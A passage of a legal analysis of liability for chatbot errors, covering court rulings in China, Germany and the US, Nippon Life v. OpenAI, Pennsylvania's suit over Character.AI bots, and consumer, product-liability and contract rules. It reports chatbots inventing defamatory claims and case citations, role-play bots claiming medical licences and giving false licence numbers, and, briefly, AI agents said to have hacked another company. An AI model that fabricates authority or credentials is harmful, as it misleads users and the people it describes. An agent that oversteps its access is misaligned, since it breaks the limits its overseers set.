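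The court had not published the judgment when the two lawyers wrote in February 2026, so its reasoning is known only second-hand. The lawyers date the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026. December is more likely, because CTILS cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had taken effect.

### Fault or strict liability?

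The user also argued that the false information had misled him. If the app had been a product, the developer could have been strictly liable for a defect. The court classified it as a service because its output has no standard, stable quality that anyone can inspect, so it required proof of fault. The court also thought that strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation. Sixth Tone reports that the court thought the developer had limited control over individual answers.

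The unpredictability of a model's output is a weak reason to favour the developer, because users also find it harder to protect themselves from output they can't predict. Other lawmakers have chosen differently. The EU's new product liability directive, for example, expressly treats software as a product.

To decide whether the developer was at fault, the court divided its duty of care into three parts.

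| Duty | What it requires | How the developer met it |
|---|---|---|
| Content review | Strict review of illegal or harmful content; for merely inaccurate content, effective steps to improve accuracy, but no guarantee | The law did not require it to check every answer |
| Disclosure | Prominent notices that AI wrote the content and may be wrong, with extra warnings on professional questions about the safety of people or property | It put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface |
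| Technical measures | Reliability at the market average, and more in fields such as healthcare and counselling | It had completed the required security filings and showed several layers of safeguards |

The market average is a modest standard, because if most assistants invent statutes at a similar rate, a developer can meet it without improving. The worst performers would still fail it, since the models in the Thai test differed widely. The accounts of the ruling do not mention legal advice among the fields that need extra care, although someone who relies on a false deadline can lose a home or a job.

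The user also failed to show any harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it unsettled what a developer must do when a hallucination could cause real injury, especially to children or other vulnerable users.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, one of them falsely connected two related Munich publishers with fraud. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop, Verlagshaus24. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It mentioned subscription traps, linked the publishers to unrelated companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

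The publishers' lawyer complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

On 28 May, the Munich regional court (LG München I) granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted (case 26 O 869/26). Google had relied on a 2018 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine must act on other people's content only after learning of an obvious violation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies three grounds on which the court instead treated the overviews as Google's own statements.

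Google's system had answered the question in its own words, under its own headings and with its own advice, whereas a search engine lists links and short extracts. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

The court gave more weight to the second ground, that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other companies. The first source cited, a law firm's article, warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishers. A lawyer makes the same kind of error by citing a real case for a rule it doesn't contain.

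The third ground was that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. German press law already protects people from a misleading front page that many will read without opening the newspaper. The overview likewise stood on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. Their view of readers fits Ding's experiment, in which participants seldom checked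 citations.

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. It did not stop Google from stating that they worked with a particular debt collector, because the statement was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The publishers also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but the court found that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most infer it. This finding is puzzling because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scheme that operates in this way. The judges may have read the warning as describing the scheme rather than the publishers.

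Google must pay a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, plus 80% of the court costs. The publishers did not ask for damages. German law allows an injunction of this kind without proof of fault, so Google's efforts to improve accuracy were no defence. The original text had disappeared, but that was no defence either, because the system might generate it again. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google announced in June that it would appeal, so the ruling was not yet final.

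### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat Google's generated answers as Google's own commercial communication. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI texts that named its brands and listed sellers of cheaper imitations. The court rejected the distributor's trademark claim because Google did not steer the content of the texts and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's material.

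*KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin texts largely repeated the linked pages, while the Munich overviews added claims that the linked pages did not contain. That explains the different results, but the courts still disagree about how much control Google has. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence its algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that Google did not direct what the texts contained.

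In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Search engines have always organised information automatically, and the firm fears that companies will restrict too much content if courts attribute every generated answer to them. That is a reasonable objection to the Munich court's argument about wording and structure, but a weaker one to the argument about invented claims, which no other website had published.

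Hamburg's regional court ruled against xAI in LG Hamburg (2025). In August 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted that the campaign group Campact received much of its money from the federal government. The post cited the television news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI, which had to prove the claim, offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on an account it operated. It also said users would give Grok's posts special weight because Grok described them as based on facts. A developer that advertises accuracy may therefore find it harder to rely on a disclaimer.

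A Frankfurt case from the same month shows that a misleading sentence may not be enough for liability. Plastic surgeons complained that an AI Overview made it sound as if penis enlargement surgery involved cutting through the organ. The court refused an injunction on 10 September 2025 because the next lines correctly explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments. But the court thought a false overview might unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*.

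Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that these German courts are converging on liability, and he also cites the Hamm ruling against Aesthetify. The trend is less settled than he suggests, because the Munich and Hamburg orders were both preliminary, the Frankfurt surgeons lost, and he omits the Berlin ruling.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT described a complaint against Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The real complaint did not accuse him of this, so ChatGPT had in effect summarised a complaint it invented.

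OpenAI first argued that no ChatGPT answer could be defamatory. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company claimed that the output is "probabilistic" and so never a statement of fact. The company also called ChatGPT a private drafting tool whose users are responsible for the text, which would mean that OpenAI had not published anything. These arguments would protect a developer however confidently its chatbot accused someone of a crime. The court declined to dismiss the case in January 2024.

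In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, any one of which would have defeated the defamation claim (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

The judge first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate (quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). He also admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

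Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. He could not prove even ordinary negligence. Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, attributes this to OpenAI's industry-leading work on reducing hallucinations and its efforts to warn users. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI both as evidence of care and as a reason for readers to doubt the answer. Walters also could not show any damage that the law would compensate.

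Accounts of the case differ on how broadly the first reason applies. Quinn Emanuel says the court found that the disclaimers meant "no reasonable person" could have taken the output as fact. The passage quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) refers more narrowly to a reasonable reader in this journalist's position. On the narrower reading, the first reason might not have defeated Walters's claim if the reader had believed the accusation and repeated it, but he would still have had to prove fault and damage. The ruling comes from a state trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

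### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a member of a legal forum posts an invented statute, the forum is generally not liable for it. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create.

A developer could argue that a chatbot only rearranges other people's text, much as a search engine does. That argument is weaker when the chatbot invents an authority than when it accurately repeats a false statement from a website, because no other source contains the invented rule. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an opinion piece, makes a similar point about *Wolf River v. Google*, a lawsuit over an AI Overview. The plaintiff alleges that the overview made claims found nowhere on the internet and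 cited sources that did not contain them. According to the article, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generated text.

A federal court in California came closer to deciding the issue in March 2026, when it let *Bouck v. Meta* proceed on the theory that Meta's AI tools had helped create unlawful advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter conclude that platforms may lose the protection for such advertisements if other courts agree. But the court was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the decision does not bind other courts and that the appeals court may never endorse it.

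Another case against Google is going ahead. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its former chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) refused to dismiss the claim, though Starbuck still has to prove it. She described the claim as opening "a new frontier for defamation law".

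*Walters* shows that a developer may not need Section 230 immunity to avoid liability. Quinn Emanuel points out that OpenAI won under the ordinary rules on fault and damages. Without the immunity, a plaintiff can try to prove her case, but she must still satisfy those rules.

### Why the outcomes differ

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants wanted. The German claimants who won asked the court to stop a statement, while the Chinese user and Walters wanted money.

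| Ruling | Who sued | What readers saw | Proof of financial loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | The user | Prominent warnings | Needed, but missing | No damages |
| *Walters* | The person described | Repeated warnings | No recoverable damage shown | No damages |
| Munich | The companies described | An "AI Overview" label, with details behind a menu | Not needed | Most of the injunction granted |
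| Hamburg | The group described | A chatbot that called its answers fact-based | Not needed | Injunction granted |

A warning's effect also depends on who sues. A user who sees it and relies on the answer anyway may have acted unreasonably. A defamed person could not have protected himself by reading it, so it matters only if it stops other people from believing the accusation. The Georgia court had evidence that the one known reader did not believe the accusation, while the Munich court was dealing with a text that any customer might see.

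General warnings may be better at defeating legal claims than at changing what people believe. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring the doubtful statements affected readers' trust more than telling them that AI had written the text. A court that wants warnings to protect users as well as developers could ask whether the warning appeared next to the statement that needed checking.

Telling the developer about an error matters most when its system may repeat the error. Google could have compared the overview with its sources after the publishers complained, but it did not. The Munich court left open whether Google would have been liable without that complaint. The Chinese user disputed in the chat the false answer about a campus, which is not the same as notifying the company. A quick complaint can't help someone who has already missed a deadline because of a single answer in a private chat.

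Users who can prove a loss have an advantage over defamed people, because a receipt for a wasted fee is easier to produce than evidence of a damaged reputation. But the user must also show that the answer caused the loss. A tenant who gives up her flat after reading an invented notice period could show this more easily than one who already planned to move. Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI involves a third kind of claimant, the opponent of a litigant who used ChatGPT, and raises the separate issue of licensing.

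### Why Hangzhou and *Moffatt* can both be right

The Hangzhou and Air Canada rulings both depended on fault. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care, while the developer in the Hangzhou case documented its warnings and safeguards. Air Canada's customer, Jake Moffatt, also proved that he had lost money, which the Hangzhou user did not.

The companies also had different relationships with the people who asked. Air Canada was selling a flight and answering a question about its own refund terms, which it could look up and test in advance, so it is reasonable to expect the airline to know them. The Chinese developer offered a general-purpose assistant and had no special knowledge of a university's campuses. A software company can't reasonably be expected to check every fact about every institution.

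If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT and received the same false 90-day rule, he would have had no claim against Air Canada, because the airline had not made the statement or presented ChatGPT as its representative. OpenAI would have answered a claim with the arguments that succeeded in Hangzhou: it had warned its users, taken reasonable steps and sold him no ticket. He would probably have borne the same loss himself.

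The promise of 100,000 yuan is harder to reconcile with *Moffatt*, because it concerned what the developer itself would pay. The British Columbia tribunal treated everything on the airline's website as the airline's own statement, but the Hangzhou court did not treat the app's promise as the developer's. The facts still justify different results. Air Canada used its bot to answer questions about refunds, while nothing suggests that the Chinese developer used its assistant to settle complaints. The Chinese user also already knew that the app had been wrong when it made the promise.

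A developer would be in Air Canada's position if its support bot invented refund terms for its own subscriptions, much as Cursor's bot invented a login policy. Anyone who lost money by relying on such an answer could cite *Moffatt*, and the developer could not plausibly claim that it didn't know its own terms.

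## Can a chatbot break the laws on professional licences?

A developer that takes reasonable care can still break a licensing law, because such laws forbid anyone without a licence from doing certain work, however well they do it. American states allow only licence holders to practise law or medicine. Lawyers call practising law without a licence the "unauthorised practice of law".

Patients usually can't judge a diagnosis themselves, so the state checks a doctor's training in advance and can take the licence away later. Licensing also protects the public from fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. The court thought the licensing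 rule protected the client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

Licensing also limits competition, and some states once did not require it for lawyers. An 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave the same right to every voter. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, after companies began competing with lawyers for work outside the courtroom.

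A chatbot that claims to hold a professional licence is inventing authority, because no licensing board gave it one. The claim implies that the chatbot passed the exams, can lose the licence for bad advice and must keep the client's secrets. The implied duty of secrecy can matter a great deal in a lawsuit. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's queries to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had no attorney-client privilege because Claude was not his attorney, as Bayles (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*. Someone who believed that a chatbot was her lawyer might tell it her whole strategy, which her opponent might then be able to read.

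### A settled claim and 88 court documents

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is among the first cases about whether a chatbot's developer can be held to have practised law without a licence. The facts below are allegations from the insurer's complaint, except for the court's ruling on the settlement.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life, stopped her payments in 2021, and she sued (Nippon Life, 2026). In January 2024, she accepted a settlement and gave up all further claims. A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case.

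Dela Torre uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025, finding that she had changed her mind about a valid agreement and that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit she had started against two other companies.

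By March 2026, Dela Torre had produced 88 motions, notices and similar documents in the two cases, counting a filing that appears in two of Nippon's lists only once. Nippon attributes them to ChatGPT largely because of their style, including "scales of justice" symbols beside the headings. Style can mislead, but she also described ChatGPT in a filing as a tool designed to help people like her.

### The case that half existed

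One of her filings, from April 2025, cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013)". According to the filing, a federal court in South Carolina had refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration, a private alternative to a court hearing. Page 602 of that volume is part of a Tennessee case about unpaid overtime, and page 609 is part of another about job discrimination. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it gave them the same volume, page and year, with a summary.

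Bayles found a real case with the same name, so Nippon went too far in concluding that the decision "never happened". In *Carr v. Gateway, Inc* (2011), a man who had bought a computer accused its manufacturer of misrepresenting the processor's speed. Troutman's *Supreme Court of Illinois Rules Consumer Arbitration Clause Unenforceable* explains that the sales contract required arbitration by a specific organisation, which had stopped taking consumer disputes, so the Supreme Court of Illinois held the clause unenforceable.

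The filing therefore combined a real case name and a roughly similar outcome with the wrong court, year, location and subject. The citation is still fabricated, but a judge who searched only for the name would have found a case in which a company failed to force a customer into arbitration.

The citation is only a small part of Nippon's claim. Dela Torre filed the citation three months after she first tried to reopen the case, and the insurer's costs come mainly from answering so many documents. If Nippon wins, the ruling may establish that a developer can be liable for legal help its chatbot gives, but leave undecided whether the developer is liable when the chatbot invents a case.

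### Three claims against OpenAI

Nippon sued OpenAI in the federal court for northern Illinois on 4 March 2026. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

| Claim | What Nippon must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it | She wanted to undo the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT |
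| Abuse of process | She misused court procedures for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | OpenAI would have to have known her purpose |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | The statute refers to a "person", and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not one |

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and use a research aid, and that the judges in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. In July, it added that the claims were barred by Illinois's litigation privilege, which shields people from being sued over what they say in a lawsuit (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Says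 Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit*).

Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its tools, so it does not matter whether ChatGPT can intend anything. It argued that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited OpenAI's report on AI agents that had hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, and Nippon contrasted this with OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a program that predicts words.

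The replies on intent and knowledge look weak. Software that scans millions of conversations for abuse does not give anyone at OpenAI knowledge of one woman's settlement. Training a model to be helpful is also very different from wanting a particular user to break a particular contract. The behaviour of a different system in a hacking incident adds little to the argument.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are compatible on the first two claims, since a form book can help a litigant even though it contains nothing about her case, but they are harder to reconcile on the third. In 1933, the Illinois Supreme Court defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers and advising clients on legal matters, and the definition does not mention the adviser's state of mind. Kalish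 considers that an unlicensed friend who drafted Dela Torre's motions would plainly have broken the law.

Nippon made this claim harder for itself by relying on the older of two Illinois statutes. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise law. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, from 1917, forbids corporations to provide legal services, and Kalish calls it the obvious fit. If Nippon had relied on the 1917 act, the argument that ChatGPT is not a person would have mattered much less, because OpenAI is a corporation.

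An earlier case shows that using software does not exempt a business from the licensing laws. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let customers sue a company that used their answers to a questionnaire to prepare legal documents. The judge reasoned that using a computer program "does not change the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's employees, who were not lawyers, reviewed the documents, and nobody at OpenAI reviewed Dela Torre's. LegalZoom was also sued by its own customers, whereas Nippon is the opponent of Dela Torre, the person the licensing law is meant to protect, and Dela Torre has defended ChatGPT in court.

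Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon should have sued over the product's design. It says a legal chatbot may compare warranties for a car buyer, but the developer should build it to refuse to draw conclusions about a user's own legal position. The article proposes fixed refusals, records of how the system reached each answer, and notices about information the system lacks, such as the local court's rules. It also claims that OpenAI's publicity about ChatGPT passing the bar exam led Dela Torre to trust it. Nippon does not allege this, and mentions the exam in its complaint only to point out that ChatGPT passed it but has no licence.

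The design argument avoids the question of whether a machine can practise law, but it revives the dispute about whether a chatbot is a product. The proposed refusals would also make the tool much less useful, since most people with a legal problem want to know about their own case.

OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Mark McCreary, a lawyer quoted by Bayles, expects this to protect the company against claims about later conversations. The change might help less with the licensing claim, because telling customers not to use a service does not give a company the licence required to provide it. In early October 2026, the case was still pending and the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion.

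### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, a site where users talk to customisable characters, is based on a chatbot's alleged claim to be a licensed professional, whereas Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

A state investigator opened a conversation with "Emilie", a character whose description began "Doctor of psychiatry", and wrote about feeling sad and empty. The bot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it answered, "It's within my remit as a Doctor", according to the allegations reported by Michigan Public (2026). It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

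Pennsylvania sued on 1 May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks for an injunction. The Act expressly allows one without proof that anyone was injured, so the state avoids an obstacle that helped defeat the claims for damages in Hangzhou and Georgia. Governor Shapiro's administration also wants a preliminary injunction to stop such bots while the case continues, and says Character.AI has more than 20 million users a month.

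Other companies' bots do this too. A reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA described symptoms to popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted.

The test shows how easily a user can obtain an invented licence, but not how often users come across one by accident. On some sites, the reporter had to write a description to create a doctor, and the bots gave licence numbers only when prompted. A company could argue that such a character is as fictional as a doctor in a television series, although a television doctor can't respond to a viewer's own illness. The defence is stronger when a user invents the doctor for a story than when the site offers a ready-made psychiatrist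 to someone who describes real symptoms.

A private lawsuit in California makes a broader claim than Pennsylvania's. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on mental health treatment. If giving advice is enough to break the law, a chatbot could do so even while stating clearly that it is not a doctor.

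### Banning the claim or banning the advice

Some new laws and bills deal only with false claims to be licensed. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing health advice, and lets the licensing boards enforce the ban. A New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

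Other states also restrict the service. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

A ban on false claims hardly harms users. A made-up licence number contains no medical or legal information, so a patient loses nothing useful when a developer blocks it. She may benefit, because she no longer has a false reason to believe the rest of the answer.

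Banning the advice itself is much harder to justify. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, and the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people on low incomes, reported in 2022 that it turned down half of the 1.9 million requests it receives each year for lack of resources. The Stanford law professor David Engstrom told Bayles that licensing can also protect lawyers' earnings. He thinks policymakers should consider that, for some people, the alternative to an imperfect tool is no help.

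Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts answers that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation says that legal aid lawyers spend much of their day telling people they can't do what they want, while a chatbot tends to find a way it might be possible. A litigant who follows the chatbot's advice may spend months on a hopeless claim and end up owing her opponent's costs.

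Which of them is right depends on what the chatbot replaces. A tenant who would otherwise miss a court date may be better off with a flawed draft than with none. Dela Torre had a lawyer, and according to Nippon he had given her the correct answer before she asked ChatGPT. A ban on posing as a professional would not have helped her, because ChatGPT had not claimed to hold a licence. A ban on tailored legal advice might have stopped the filings, but it would also have stopped the tenant's draft.

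## Which laws, contracts and insurance move the loss, and who should bear it?

Suppose an online shop's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, each to a different customer. If 0.5% of the answers invent a policy, and each invented policy costs the customer $50, 500 customers lose $25,000 in total. They bear that loss themselves unless the law makes the shop pay. The shop may then be able to recover the money from the bot's developer or an insurer.

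### Laws against blaming the AI

Two American states have passed laws that stop companies from using "the AI did it" as a defense. In Utah, a company that breaks a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement". The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this rule to every statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. So if it is deceptive for a shop to promise a refund it doesn't give, it is still deceptive when a chatbot writes the promise.

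The rule removes an excuse but doesn't entitle the customer to money. The original 2024 version gave customers no right to sue, according to Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI-focused consumer protection bill*. The current chapter preserves any other remedies customers have, so a misled customer would rely on those.

The chapter also sets its own penalties for breaches such as failing to disclose that a bot is a bot when a customer clearly asks. A court can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation, order it to give up the money it gained, and have that money paid to the people it injured. A company that labels its bot throughout the conversation can't be penalized for non-disclosure, but the label doesn't protect it if the bot invents a refund policy.

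Since January 2026, California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers both the shop and the bot's developer. It also seems to cover a lawyer whose client sues over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with the argument the bill bars. It gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this by letting defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault.

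The shop could therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the bot's answer, or that the developer was to blame. The customer must prove the same things as before. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

### Misleading statements to consumers

Laws against misleading consumers can do more for the 500 customers, because they often apply without proof of carelessness and a regulator can enforce them. In the United States, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the law firm Revision Legal, FTC guidance holds businesses to what they tell customers, even when software writes it. The firm's examples of risky chatbot statements are ordinary, such as "Your order is fully refundable". Customers can't sue under the FTC Act,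 so they depend on the agency or on state law.

The British Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. In one example, an agent handling refunds ignores the shop's extended returns period. The regulator expects the business to have someone with suitable experience review such conversations regularly, and to correct the agent quickly.

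A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers affected. Few people would go to court over $50, so customers may benefit more from compensation that a regulator obtains for everyone than from a right to sue.

In private claims in England, an employer is normally liable for the wrongs its employees commit at work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, concluded in 2026 that this rule does not apply to an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. It also thought a court would probably treat what a website chatbot tells customers as the business's own statement, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. The taskforce's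 statement is influential but doesn't bind courts.

The Hamm court used Germany's law on misleading commercial practices to stop a company's bot from inventing medical titles. EU rules also require member states to give consumers harmed by such practices access to compensation, though nobody sought it in that case.

### The EU's product liability directive

The EU's new rules on defective products look more powerful because they impose strict liability. They will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers.

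A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand could therefore be liable even if it was not at fault. A shop that gives a supplier's chatbot its own name and logo might be liable in the same way.

A customer who loses $50 to an invented refund rule would still get nothing under the directive, because it excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury, property damage or data loss. The directive compensates people only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive also covers financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost after an injury.

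| What the chatbot invents | What happens | Would the directive help? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund policy | A passenger pays the full fare | No, because she loses only money |
| A notice period | A tenant gives up her flat | No, unless it causes her a recognised illness |
| A clinical guideline | A patient takes the wrong dose and is injured | Probably, if she can prove a defect that caused the injury |
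| A planning rule | A homeowner tears down a lawful fence | Unclear, because she destroyed the property herself |

Even against the injured patient, a developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The directive does not count information as a product, so its rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The patient could reply that the program that generated the answer was defective, whereas an e-reader only displays what an author wrote. The directive doesn't specify how to treat text that the product itself composes, so courts will have to decide.

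If she overcame that objection, the directive would make her case easier to prove. Once she had shown her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the company refused. The company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defense would probably fail because hallucination is so well known.

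Strict product liability is narrower in British law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that it typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing those rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help people sue for carelessness. It would have lowered the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

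That directive would have been closer to what a misled customer needs. Her chat log shows what the bot told her, but she usually has no evidence of how the shop tested it. Access to the shop's records could have provided that evidence, though hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to read them for a $50 claim.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal a big mistake, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considered the existing AI Act sufficient. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build, sell and use AI systems, so it offers little to someone who wants her money back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared faulty AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The comparison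 suits an invented refund policy less well than it suits physical harm, which the product liability directive already covers.

### Contracts between the developer and the deployer

If the shop has to compensate its customers, its contract with the developer largely determines whether it can recover the money. Companies can allocate the risks of AI between them and limit their liability, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains.

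A warranty disclaimer means the developer does not promise accurate answers, so a false answer is not a breach of contract. A cap limits what the developer owes if it does breach the contract, often to the fees it received over a certain period. An indemnity requires one company to cover the other's losses from specified claims.

Suppose the shop pays its customers the full $25,000 and pays the developer $12,000 a year for the bot. With a disclaimer in the developer's contract, the shop would normally bear the whole loss. If the developer had promised accurate answers but capped its liability at a year's fees, it would owe $12,000 and the shop would bear $13,000. If the developer had given the shop an uncapped indemnity against customers' claims, it would owe all $25,000. An indemnity can also require the shop to pay if a customer sues the developer.

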